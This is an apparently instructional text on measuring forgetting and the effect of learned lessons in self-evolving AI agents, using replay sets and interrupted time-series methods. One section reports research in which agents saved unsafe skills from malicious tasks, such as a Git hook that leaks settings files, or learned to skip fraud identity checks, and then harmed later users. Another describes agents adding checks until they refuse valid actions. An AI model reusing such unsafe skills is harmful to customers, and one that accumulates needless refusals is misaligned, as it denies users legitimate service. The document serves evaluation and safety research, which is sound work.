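Suppose an agent fails a gift-card task at first, passes it after ten updates and fails it again after twenty. Backward transfer over the twenty updates is zero, because the first and last results are the same, but forgetting is 1, because it is measured from the best result. Rerunning every old task after every update would take a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues look for the best result only at selected checkpoints. In their experiments, many memory methods with strong average scores still showed significant forgetting.

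The optimizer's curse biases this measure of forgetting upwards, because the measure uses the best of several results. If an agent never changes and succeeds on each task with a probability of 0.7, its chance of at least one success on a task in three independent tests is 97.3%, so it will seem to have forgotten 27 points. The operator can correct for this by testing a frozen snapshot as many times as the learning agent and subtracting the snapshot's apparent forgetting from the agent's. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias.

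### SEAGym's replay of 80 tasks

In Zheng and colleagues' SEAGym, the agent learns from 80 tasks, a mix of computer work and hard mathematics and physics questions. It never learns from the other three sets, which are 35 validation tasks for tracking snapshots of the agent, 55 test tasks of the same kinds, and 80 computer science and engineering questions that test whether gains carry over. In the main runs, the agent goes through its 80 learning tasks five times and updates itself after every 20 tasks. To check for forgetting, the researchers run saved snapshots on the learning tasks again, a step they call replay.

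The tasks were replayed with an agent that could rewrite its instructions, its tools and the software between the base model and those tools. The agent solved 34 of the 80 tasks before learning, only 6 after the fourth pass, and 43 after the fifth. Those 43 included 13 tasks it had failed before learning, but it now failed 4 that it had originally solved.

A software fault caused the fall to 6. In one of its updates, the agent had broken the code that assembles messages for the base model, and many runs ended in errors. The next pass repaired the code, and many tasks immediately succeeded again. Lost lessons alone could not explain the fall, since the agent had solved 34 tasks before it had learned anything.

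The difference affects what the operator should repair. If the refund agent could edit its own software, and every type of request began failing on the same morning, the operator should first restore yesterday's code and keep today's lessons. If only gift card requests failed, the operator should check the lessons about gift cards.

Some of the 13 gains and 4 losses may be luck, because each snapshot attempted each task only once. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 13 of the 17 changes would be gains about 2.5% of the time. The agent had also learned from the replay tasks, so better evidence of improvement comes from the held-out test, where the success rate rose from 40.0% to 49.1%.

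SEAGym's summary measure of forgetting subtracts the final average from the starting average and counts any rise as zero. This agent therefore scores zero for forgetting, even though it now fails four tasks it used to solve. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of how memory can mislead agents, counts gains and regressions separately so that gains don't hide regressions.

A test at the end of learning can also miss a good earlier snapshot. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of agent only on academic questions, its snapshot after the third pass solved 47.3% of the related test tasks, but the final one solved none. An operator who had kept only the final snapshot could not have gone back to the better one.

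### The worst-tenth average

The retention results from EvoPathBench, the trading benchmark, show another way that average losses mislead. In a third of its streams, an agent learns from two episodes of one kind of market and then three of other kinds. Lin and colleagues test the agent on the same held-out episode before and after the three unrelated episodes.

| | Never learns | SkillOpt | SkillBoost | SkillX |
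|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streams in which the score fell | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 10.6% |
| Average loss when it fell | 3.11 | 5.63 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Worst-tenth average | 7.46 | 12.67 | 5.80 | 2.36 |
| Average change, gains included | −0.08 | −0.72 | +0.86 | +0.23 |

Even the agent that never learned did worse the second time in nearly a quarter of the streams, because its decisions vary from run to run. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, but much further when it did. A simple count of declines would miss the size of those drops and make SkillOpt look safe.

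The *worst-tenth average*, the mean of the largest tenth of the losses, makes such cases visible. In finance, it is called conditional value at risk. Suppose one refund agent loses 2 points on each of ten request types, while another loses 20 points on gift cards and nothing on the other nine. Both lose 2 points on average, but their worst-tenth averages are 2 and 20.

A low loss isn't enough to recommend a method. SkillX lost little, but it had also learned little, and in changed markets it did slightly worse than the agent that never learned. SkillBoost gained more from learning, and its worst-tenth average was still smaller than the non-learning agent's, although its score fell in about a fifth of the streams.

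### Protecting what already works

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tried to prevent such losses during the update itself. They used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. For each, they built a workflow on simple tasks and made two copies, which then learned from complex tasks. One copy rewrote its workflow freely after failures. The other followed *capability-preserving evolution*, which adds a penalty for disturbing what worked before:

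quantity to minimise = loss on new tasks + λ × departure from what worked before

With λ at zero, the agent is optimized only for new tasks. A higher λ protects old abilities but leaves less freedom to learn. In this experiment, the researchers gave the model that rewrote the workflow a description of what the original did well, instead of a numerical penalty. The description covered the original's main objectives, its rules for output and the failures it avoided.

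After learning, the free copy succeeded on 41.8% of simple tasks and the protected copy on 52.8%. Because both figures were measured after learning, the 11-point gap shows the benefit of protection and not how much either copy forgot. The protected copy also did better on complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%), so protection didn't reduce learning here. The tests may have been small. The percentages would fit as few as 14 simple airline tasks, which would make the airline gap a single task. However, the protected copy also had higher averages on both simple and complex tasks when a weaker model rewrote the workflow.

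The free copy did worse partly because it tended to add another check to its workflow after each failure. A single check might prevent an error, but together they rejected valid actions that looked unusual and ended conversations that the agent could have saved. A refund agent could drift the same way, until it required an invoice, an order number and a photograph for every return, however small.

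Yu and colleagues also tested agents with limited room for skills. When the tasks moved from geometry to number theory, an unprotected agent gradually replaced its geometry skills with new ones, while the protected agent made room by merging similar skills.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

Merging and rewriting lessons can damage them even if the tasks never change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 grid puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model then went through the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and revised its lessons after each. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in a single pass, it still solved every one.

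The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger follow-up used 33 puzzles and ten full runs. The model solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. That 20-point loss is still large, and it occurred even though the correct solutions were available throughout.

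To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the agent could do when it updated its lessons:

| What the agent may do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

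Zhang and colleagues found that banning rewriting added 6.8 points, and that hiding the old lessons as well added another 20. They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures suggest at least as strongly that old lessons influence new ones. An early mistake can affect each later lesson, as when the refund agent reads its own wrong rule about discounts while it reviews the next bundle return.

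The agents also combined puzzles that needed different methods and dropped the conditions that limited where a lesson applied. In an online shopping test, one workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results without buying anything. Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

Stronger models also declined. An agent on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory. With full control over its memory, it peaked at 58% and then fell to 48% by step 400. The optimizer's curse accounts for part of any fall from a peak, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points below its score without memory, and the choice of peak can't explain that gap because the comparison doesn't use the peak.

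These results don't rule out useful reorganisation. Claude's dreaming pass fixed its note about Mt. Moon by going back to the transcript, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the raw records were the most reliable source. The refund shop should therefore keep its case records after the agent has turned them into lessons. Once a month, it could have a copy of the agent write a new lesson store from those records in one pass, then compare its test results with those of the store built by the nightly revisions. If the new store does better, the nightly revisions have probably done damage.

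### Forgetting a rule that no longer holds

Some forgetting is correct. After the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, the agent should stop accepting returns made on day 20. If it also began refusing returns made on day 10, it would have lost an ability it should have kept.

*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026), a paper on agents in businesses, distinguishes the accidental loss of valid knowledge from the deliberate retirement of obsolete rules. It proposes deciding whether each piece of knowledge should influence the agent now, lie dormant or be retired. A dormant rule can come back if the shop restores the 30-day period at Christmas. Dormancy isn't suitable for data the law requires the shop to erase, because the agent can still recover it. For the replay set, the simplest precaution is to give every answer a start date and, once the rule changes, an end date.

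Agents often fail to retire old rules. *PACMI* (2026), which presents a method for managing outdated memories, points out that an old memory can still match a request closely, so the agent keeps retrieving it. For example, a note about the 30-day return period is very relevant to a question about returns, even though the note is now wrong.

Keeping score of each lesson may not help either. Some agents add a point when a lesson helps and subtract one when it harms, and delete it when the score falls far enough. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses this practice mathematically. Suppose that after 1 July the 30-day rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of the cases where the agent uses it. It is still right three times out of four, so its score tends to rise. If q is its failure rate and q is below one half, the chance that the agent never retires the rule is

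at least 1 − 2q with the counters in ACE

at least 1 − (q / (1 − q))² with those in ExpeL, another method that learns from experience

For q = 0.25, these chances are at least 50% and 89%. A replay case with a return on day 20 would expose the old rule at once.

Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or a skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, infers that operators must check these copies and derived rules separately. The shop should search everything the agent has stored for other mentions of 30 days and then rerun the replay cases.

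Lin and colleagues tested how well agents revise a rule from experience alone. After three trading episodes, the market began to work differently, and the agent had two more episodes to notice. They measured the agent's gain under the new conditions and subtracted the change in an agent that never learned. Single-evidence memory had the largest gain after both episodes, at 0.716. SkillBoost's gain shrank from 0.666 after one episode to 0.284 after two. None of these gains was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so the test did not show that any method could revise rules reliably. When the shop changes a policy, it should edit the affected lessons itself instead of waiting for the agent to work out the change from complaints.

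### Losing safe behaviour

New lessons can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose a fraudster persuades the refund agent to pay a refund to a new card without an identity check. The payment goes through, nobody complains that day, and the agent saves the steps as a quick way to handle lost cards. A month later, an honest customer asks about a lost card, and the agent skips the check because the saved steps don't include it.

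In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure with 25 sequences of 21 computer tasks. Each sequence began with nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones on related subjects, alternating in groups of three. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook (a small program that runs automatically in a software project) that sends private settings files to an outside address. Later, a new user asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and leaks that user's settings too. Without that skill, it handles the same request safely.

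The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same base model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the final tasks, compared with 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones.

That control suggests the malicious tasks caused most of the harm. But in another test on two of the combinations, the rate was already 16.0% with no malicious tasks, and it rose to 35.3% after the first three. The risk from ordinary work is therefore uncertain. Half the learning tasks in the main experiment were malicious, far more than most shops would see, although three were enough to cause most of the harm.

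Learning helped the agents complete more of the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but harm on the malicious tasks rose in 17. Success rates would not have revealed the increase in harm. One skill can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step.

The researchers' defence, SafeEvolve, cuts unsafe steps out of new skills and ranks risky skills lower in the search. With two learning methods on the agent OpenClaw, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of final tasks the agent completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version replays a few harmless tasks before it accepts a repaired skill, and it had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%. The refund agent's replay set likewise needs legitimate requests as well as fraudulent ones, because an agent that refuses every request about a lost card would pass a test made up only of fraud.

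### Building a replay set

A replay set is a collection of tasks that the operator runs repeatedly to check for lost abilities. Past cases are a natural source, but exact copies make a weak test. Zhang and colleagues found that after repeated practice on one kind of puzzle, agents still solved the puzzles they had seen but failed on simple variations. The refund shop should therefore write variants of old cases with different products, amounts and wording. These should be held-out tasks that the nightly gate does not use.

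A set of 240 cases for the refund agent might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the set | Cases | What it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cases for each of 12 request types, including some that the agent handled well before it had lessons | 168 | Lost abilities and interference |
| Pairs that look alike but need different answers | 32 | Lessons that apply too broadly |
| Fraud attempts, and honest requests that resemble them | 40 | Lost caution, or too much of it |

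Each type has the same number of cases because gift cards might appear only twice in a random sample of requests, and a complete loss of that ability would then barely change the average. Fourteen cases are enough to catch a fairly small loss. If the agent normally solves every gift-card case and an update breaks a fifth of them, the chance that all 14 still pass is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. With five cases, it would be 33%.

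A single failure may still be bad luck. When a case that used to pass fails, the operator can run it five times with the old snapshot and five times with the new one. If the old snapshot passes all five and the new one passes only one, the loss is probably real. The report should give the number of cases lost and gained for each type, followed by the average result for the worst tenth of types. With only 12 types, that average is little more than the worst result, so it will vary a lot from week to week. The operator should count serious errors, such as a payment to a fraudster, separately and check which lessons the agent had retrieved.

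How often to run the set depends on how fast the agent changes and what the tests cost. Chen and colleagues tested their agents after every 50 tasks. The refund agent is updated nightly, after 200 requests, so there is no reason to test it more than once a night. If each case takes 18,400 tokens, as in the earlier log entry, the full set uses about 4.4 million, more than a day of live work. A nightly test of 40 cases, two from each type and 16 on fraud, would add about 20% to the daily bill. The shop could run this smaller test every night before the new store goes live, and the full set once a week. It should also run the full set before any change to the base model, the tools or the memory instructions, and after any large reorganisation of the store.

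If the weekly test finds a loss, the operator can use the saved snapshots to find which night's update caused it. The operator tests the snapshot from the middle of the week on the affected cases, then keeps halving the remaining period. With seven updates, three tests are enough if the ability stayed lost. The weekly test can miss a fault that comes and goes within the week, like the one in SEAGym's agent, so the small nightly test is worth running.

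Each full test should also run last week's snapshot and one from three months ago on the current cases. If the agent loses half a point a week on bundle returns, the loss will be too small to distinguish from noise in any weekly comparison. After three months the gap is about six points, which starts to become detectable with several runs per case.

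## Estimating the effect of lessons from deployment records

Replay tests show how the agent handles cases the operator has prepared. Its live records cover the requests customers actually sent, including kinds nobody thought to test. But the shop has only one refund agent, and once the shop switches lessons on, every customer deals with the agent that has them, so no version without lessons handles the same week's requests for comparison.

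Public health researchers have this problem whenever a law or vaccine reaches a whole population at once, and they often address it with an *interrupted time series*. They collect regular measurements from well before and well after the change, fit a line to the earlier ones, and extend that line past the date of the change. The extended line estimates what would have happened without the change, and the gap between it and the real results estimates the effect.

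### A trend that began before the change

In April 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors up to a quarter of their income for meeting quality targets, several of them for high blood pressure. *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension* (Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2011) tracked the records of 470,725 patients month by month. Before the scheme, the share of patients whose blood pressure was measured in a given month was already rising by 0.15 percentage points a month. When the scheme began, the level changed by 0.85 points (95% interval −3.04 to 4.74) and the monthly trend changed by −0.01, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

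That interval is wide enough to include a gain of four points. But the study estimated changes in the number of drugs that doctors prescribed to within about a point, and found none there either. Comparing the average month before with the average month after would have suggested an improvement, because the existing trend of 0.15 points a month would alone have produced a gain of about six points in blood pressure checks.

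Naci and Soumerai (2016), in *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, describe two studies of the same scheme that had looked favourable. In one, the share of patients who met a cholesterol target rose from 47% in April 2004 to 71% two years later, but the study had no earlier measurements. The other recorded a score for diabetes care of 61.6% in 1998, 70.4% in 2003, 81.4% in 2005 and 83.7% in 2007. The score rose faster between 2003 and 2005 than before, but two earlier measurements are too few to show whether the faster rise began before April 2004. These studies covered other conditions, so the blood pressure results don't refute them directly. But a review that Naci and Soumerai quote found no convincing evidence, in four large time-series studies of the scheme, that care improved faster afterwards.

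An operator who compares a March success rate with a June one has even less to go on than the diabetes study had.

### Segmented regression

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a step-by-step tutorial, use an equation called a *segmented regression*. (Regression has its statistical meaning here, which is fitting a line to data. It has nothing to do with a loss of performance.) In the corrected form from Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020), it reads:

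Y(t) = b0 + b1 t + b2 X(t) + b3 (t − T0) X(t) + error

Y(t) is the outcome in week t, and T0 is the week when the change begins. X(t) is 0 before T0 and 1 from then on, so the last two terms have no effect until the change.

Suppose the refund agent works without lessons for 12 weeks, and its success rate rises by 0.5 points a week, from 64.0% to 69.5%. At the start of week 13, the shop switches on a lesson store that the agent has written from its old case records, and nightly updates begin. The success rate is 72.0% that week, then rises by 0.2 points a week to 74.2% in week 24. These figures are invented and lie exactly on two straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple. Real rates would scatter around the lines.

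| Term | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Level of the first line at week 0 | 63.5% |
| b1 | Slope before the lessons | +0.5 points a week |
| b2 | Change in level when the lessons start | +2.0 points |
| b3 | Change in slope from then on | −0.3 points a week |

The average success rate was 66.75% in the first 12 weeks and 73.10% in the next 12, so the plain before-and-after gain is 6.35 points. The equation leads to a much less flattering estimate, because the first line was already rising:

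| Week | Actual rate | First line, extended | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 72.0% | 70.0% | +2.0 |
| 18 | 73.0% | 72.5% | +0.5 |
| 20 | 73.4% | 73.5% | −0.1 |
| 24 | 74.2% | 75.5% | −1.3 |

The estimated effect averages +0.35 points over the 12 weeks. The earlier trend would have produced the other 6.0 points of the gain anyway. By week 24, the agent appears to be doing slightly worse than it would have without its lessons.

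The shop shouldn't delete the store on this evidence. With 1,400 requests a week and a success rate near 70%, chance moves each weekly rate by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,400), or 1.2 points. That alone gives these standard errors:

| Estimate | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate change | +2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| Change in slope, per week | −0.3 | 0.14 | −0.6 to 0.0 |
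| Effect in week 24 | −1.3 | 1.9 | −5.1 to 2.5 |

The immediate gain and the slower growth are barely distinguishable from noise, and the final loss is indistinguishable from it. The uncertainty grows with time because a small error in the slope of the first line becomes a large one when the line is extended another 12 weeks. With 52 weeks of earlier records instead of 12, the standard error of the final estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8, provided the trend had been straight all year. Plotting days instead of weeks would add almost no information, since the number of requests stays the same.

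The tutorial's original equation multiplied X(t) by t instead of t − T0. This makes b2 the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the lessons existed. An operator who copies the equation and reads b2 as the jump would get 5.9 points for the refund agent, nearly three times the real jump.

Even with the right equation, the estimate depends slightly on which week counts as T0. If the operator sets T0 to week 12, the last week without lessons, b2 becomes 2.3. The econometrician nickchk, in *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, recommends taking the difference between the fitted values for the last period before the event and the first period after it, which here is 72.0 − 69.5, or 2.5. This is a good measure of how far the success rate moved, including the half point that comes from the existing trend. To estimate the effect of the lessons,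 the operator needs the gap in week 13 between the actual rate and the extended line, which is 2.0.

### Choosing the expected shape in advance

The equation allows both a jump and a change of slope. Other possible shapes include a jump alone, a change of slope alone, a delayed change, and a jump that fades. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape before looking at the results, based on what is known about how the intervention works.

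The worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The outcome is monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke on the heart disappear quickly, so the analysis assumed an immediate drop with no change in slope. Admissions fell by 11%. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome for this method because it takes years to develop and the delay varies from person to person.

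The choice of equation changes the conclusion about the refund agent. If the operator allows only a jump, the two periods must share one slope, estimated at 0.35 points a week, and the lessons appear to have added a lasting 2.15 points. If the equation also allows the slope to change, the estimated gain over the same 24 weeks disappears by week 20. Someone who chose the equation after seeing both results could argue either for or against the lessons.

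The expected effect depends on how the agent gets its lessons. A ready-made store of lessons, introduced all at once, should produce a jump in the outcome. An empty store that grows by a few lessons a night should change the slope instead, perhaps after a few weeks, because the agent has to meet a kind of request before it can learn from it. The refund agent started with a ready-made store and then received nightly updates, so the analysis should allow for both. Before switching the lessons on, the operator should write down T0, the outcome, and whether the analysis will allow for a jump, a change of slope, or both.

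Setting aside a short phase-in period can also be sensible. Serumaga and colleagues did this for April to June 2004, partly because new national guidelines on high blood pressure came out that June.

Customers have 14 days to reopen a case the refund agent has handled, so the results for week 24 aren't complete until week 26. If the operator fits the line earlier, the last weeks will look too good. Each case counts toward the week the agent handled it, regardless of when the complaint arrives. The same version of the grader has to mark all 24 weeks.

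### Seasons

Suppose week 1 falls in early January, when the agent handles a lot of Christmas returns, many of them gifts without a receipt. These difficult requests gradually disappear, so the success rate rises by half a point a week although the agent hasn't changed. By April they are gone, and the rise would have slowed with or without lessons. The equation attributes the slowdown to the lessons because it assumes that the first line would have continued.

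With several years of data, analysts can estimate the usual level for each calendar month, or fit a smooth yearly wave, and subtract it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues had 59 months of admissions, and their estimate barely changed when they adjusted for the season. The refund shop has 24 weeks of data, with one January and one April, so it can't separate the effect of the season from other changes in those months. It could use the difficulty ratings in the task log to compare tasks of similar difficulty, or look at records from before the agent, when clerks handled the same seasonal mix.

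The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because at 0.5 points a week the agent's success rate would pass 100% in week 74. The extended line may already be too high by week 24, since the easiest improvements usually come first. If so, the true effect of the lessons is higher than −1.3.

### Correlated errors

The standard errors above assume that one week's bad luck has nothing to do with the next week's. Real weeks aren't so independent. If a courier loses a lorry-load of parcels, complaints will arrive for a fortnight, and both weeks will fall below the line. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. In its simplest form, each week's error carries over a fixed share of the last one:

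error(t) = ρ × error(t − 1) + new noise

If ρ is 0.4, two fifths of any deviation is still there a week later. Twelve weeks correlated in this way contain less information than twelve independent ones, so an analysis that ignores the correlation will produce intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the refund agent's weekly errors were no larger than before but had a ρ of 0.4. The standard error of the immediate gain would rise from 1.0 to about 1.3, and the interval for the gain would run from −0.5 to 4.5. The true standard error would probably be higher still, because lost lorries also add variation beyond the sampling noise.

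Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais-Winsten*, show how much autocorrelation can matter, using 155 months of data on childhood pneumonia in Kenya, which introduced a new vaccine in 2011. When they ignored autocorrelation, they estimated that the vaccine reduced severe cases by 27.0%, with an interval from 11.5% to 39.8%. Adjusting for it with the Prais-Winsten method barely changed the estimate, to 26.4%, but widened the interval to between −2.2% and 47.0%, which is compatible with no effect. Two other adjustments gave narrower intervals that excluded zero, and the researchers write that it isn't obvious which adjustment is most appropriate.

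In the Prais-Winsten method, the analyst first fits the equation in the ordinary way and estimates ρ from the leftover errors. The analyst then subtracts ρ times the previous week's value from each week's value, for the outcome and every term in the equation, and fits the equation again. The first week has no predecessor, so the analyst scales it separately. If the estimate of ρ is right and the errors follow the simple form above, the remaining errors are independent.

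With few weeks, however, the estimate of ρ is poor. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated series of 6 to 100 points and found that every method underestimated the autocorrelation in short series. The 95% confidence intervals usually contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. The Durbin-Watson test, the standard check for autocorrelation, detected it in only 26% of simulations with 24 points, even when ρ was 0.8, an extreme value. A clean result from this test on 24 weeks of data is therefore very weak evidence that autocorrelation is absent.

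Turner and colleagues also reanalysed data from a hospital that tried to reduce infections by cleaning rooms with bleach. The hospital had 10 months of data before the change and 24 after, close to what a shop might have. Six methods gave similar estimates of the immediate drop in infections, but their p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095.

Bottomley and colleagues prefer Prais-Winsten, partly because it leaves the analyst no choices to make. Turner and colleagues prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates ρ with less bias, for series of 12 points or more, and ordinary fitting for shorter series. For the refund shop, which method it picks matters less than picking it in advance. Whichever it picks, it should treat the width of the interval as a minimum.

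### A comparison series

Most of these difficulties come from relying on the agent's own past. If the shop also runs a similar agent without lessons, that agent's record can show what the spring would have been like. Suppose a sister shop has one, with the same base model, the same returns policy and as many requests. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Week 1 | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
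| Agent that gets lessons in week 13 | 64.0% | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| Agent without lessons | 62.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The second agent's progress also slowed in week 13, from 0.5 points a week to 0.2, although it had no lessons. So something that affected both shops, such as the end of the Christmas returns, probably caused the slowdown. The difference between the agents rose from 2.0 points to 4.0 and stayed there, so the estimated effect in week 24 is now +2.0 instead of −1.3.

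Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several ways of using such a series. They simulated data modelled on a Scottish trial in which police officers carried naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with Glasgow as the trial area and Edinburgh as the comparison. In the simulations, another event affected both cities after the trial began. An analysis of Glasgow alone was wrong by about half the true effect. Adding Edinburgh's figures as an explanatory variable, as some published studies do, was no better. Analysing the difference between the two cities' series was among the most reliable approaches.

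The operator still has to decide whether to assume that the difference would have stayed constant without the lessons. For the refund agent, that assumption gives an effect of 2.0 points with a margin of about 1.4, ignoring autocorrelation. If the operator allows the difference to have its own trend, the margin doubles to 2.8 and the gain can no longer be distinguished from zero. Testing whether the two earlier lines are parallel can't reliably settle the choice, because in Manca and colleagues' noisier simulations with 24 points, such a test detected diverging trends only about a quarter of the time. An operator with so little data should report both results.

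The comparison agent also has to work without the lessons. If both agents read from the same lesson store, or if clerks at the sister shop copy good rules into the comparison agent's instructions, the difference between the agents will shrink and the lessons will seem less useful than they are.

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs, some with a growing library of skills and others with an empty one. On tasks in the media player VLC, the agent with skills scored 18.6 points higher once its library was in use. But it had already been 4.7 points ahead during the warm-up, when both libraries were empty. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 13.9 points. That figure is still uncertain because the study ran each version only once for each program. The researchers present their results as a description, not an estimate of the skills' effect.

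The comparison series can also come from the same business. *CARE* (2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, which operates in seven regions and has gone through five rounds of improvement. In each region, the old agent still serves some users during the same weeks, so a holiday or a bad week for couriers affects both agents. However, the old agent runs on GPT-5.4 and the new one on the company's own model. Comparing them therefore shows whether to replace the old agent, but not how much the rounds of improvement added. To measure the effect of lessons, the company would keep part of its traffic on a version of the same agent without lessons, ideally with customers assigned at random.

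### Adapting the design to nightly updates

A smoking ban interrupts the data once, but the refund agent changes every night, so 12 weeks contain 84 interruptions with only 200 requests between one and the next. That is too little data to estimate 84 separate effects, so the operator has to define a change that is large enough to detect.

**The start of learning.** The simplest choice for T0 is the day lessons begin, as in the worked example. The estimate then measures the combined effect of learning, including all the nightly updates, and can't show which updates helped or hurt. The operator has to plan a period without lessons first, because an agent that has written lessons from its first day has no earlier period to compare with.

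**Large batches.** The agent can keep writing lessons every night while the operator releases them only once every four weeks. Each release is then a clear interruption, but it has only four weeks of data on each side. If the equation allows for a trend, a batch would have to change the refund agent's success rate by about 3.5 points to stand out from sampling noise. Batches with that large an effect may be rare once the agent has learned the basics, and customers wait up to four weeks to benefit from a useful lesson.

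**Withdrawal.** Unlike a vaccine, lessons can be taken back. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention designs in which researchers introduce a measure and later withdraw it to see whether the effect reverses. The refund shop could freeze the lesson store in week 25, run the agent without it for four weeks and then restore it. If success falls when the lessons are removed and recovers when they return, it would take three separate coincidences to explain the pattern. If the lessons are good, success will be lower during those four weeks, so the shop should keep any lesson that prevents serious errors, such as a rule about identity checks.

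**Staggered starts.** A company with six refund agents in six countries could switch on lessons in the first country in week 13, in the next in week 16, and so on. An outside event might coincide with one start, but is unlikely to coincide with all of them. The company should choose the order at random. If it started with the agent that was struggling most, a recovery that would have happened anyway could be mistaken for an effect of the lessons. Each agent must also have its own lesson store, or the later agents could use lessons from the earlier ones before their own start dates.

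Researchers have used this design for coding agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) counted a software project as using an agent from the first month it accepted the agent's help. It compared 518 such projects with similar projects that had no agent. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the agents made the code about 39% more complex and increased warnings from automatic checks by about 18%, averaged over projects that started using agents at different times.

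Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then divided the projects by whether their files included written guidance for AI tools, such as coding rules. This guidance is similar to a lesson store, except that the team adds it rather than the agent. Among projects that had not used AI tools before, complexity rose by 53% without guidance and by 27% with it. The result is encouraging for written lessons, but teams chose whether to write guidance, and careful teams may both write more of it and produce simpler code. The staggered starts don't correct for this, because they separate the effect of the agent only from events in a particular month. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call their findings hypothesis-generating. Most of the guidance was also static. In a separate set of company projects, teams never modified 73.8% of such files after adding them, so the results provide little evidence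 about a store that changes every night.

When agents start using lessons at different times, the usual method is two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each agent and each week its own level and estimates one effect for all agents. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) explains that this is inadequate when the effect differs between groups or changes over time, as one would expect with an agent that keeps learning. The regression uses agents that already have lessons as a comparison for those that start later. Suppose lessons add 2 points at first and 5 points after six weeks. When the second agent starts, it gains 2 points, while the first gains another 3. Compared with the first agent, the second seems to have lost a point, although lessons helped both. Comparing each new starter only with agents that haven't started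 yet avoids this problem. The last agent to start then has no comparison, so it is worth leaving one agent without lessons until the end.

**Cumulative exposure.** Drug researchers look for a dose-response relationship, in which people who take more of a medicine show more of its effect. *Assessing the impact of prescribed medicines on health outcomes* describes analyses that show this across groups with different exposure as the strongest way to relate trends in medicine use to trends in health. A company with several agents can treat lessons as the dose:

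Y(i, t) = a(i) + w(t) + b × dose(i, t) + error

Here a(i) is the usual level of agent i, w(t) is whatever raised or lowered every agent's results in week t, and b is the effect of one unit of dose. Suppose that over 12 weeks an agent with no lessons improves by 1 point, one that has gained 40 lessons improves by 3, and one that has gained 80 improves by 5 (invented figures). Each additional 40 lessons adds 2 points, so b is 0.05 points per lesson.

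The share of requests in which the agent retrieved at least one lesson is a better measure of dose than the number of lessons in its store. The operator should also measure the dose at the start of each week. Otherwise, a week with many failures would make lessons look harmful, because the agent writes many lessons after failures. The effect of dose may not be linear, because extra lessons can stop helping or begin to conflict.

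*MedEvoEval* (2026) tested an agent acting as a doctor on the same 500 patient records four times, first without memory and then with a memory that grew from pass to pass. The agent's strict success rate rose from 9.2% to 13.6%, 27.6% and then 34.2%. Because the agent saw the same patients in every pass, this apparent dose-response relationship can't separate better general lessons from familiarity with the cases. A test on 200 new cases suggests that part of the gain was general, since the agent with the full memory needed fewer turns and had a higher overall score than the agent without memory.

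### When the design fails

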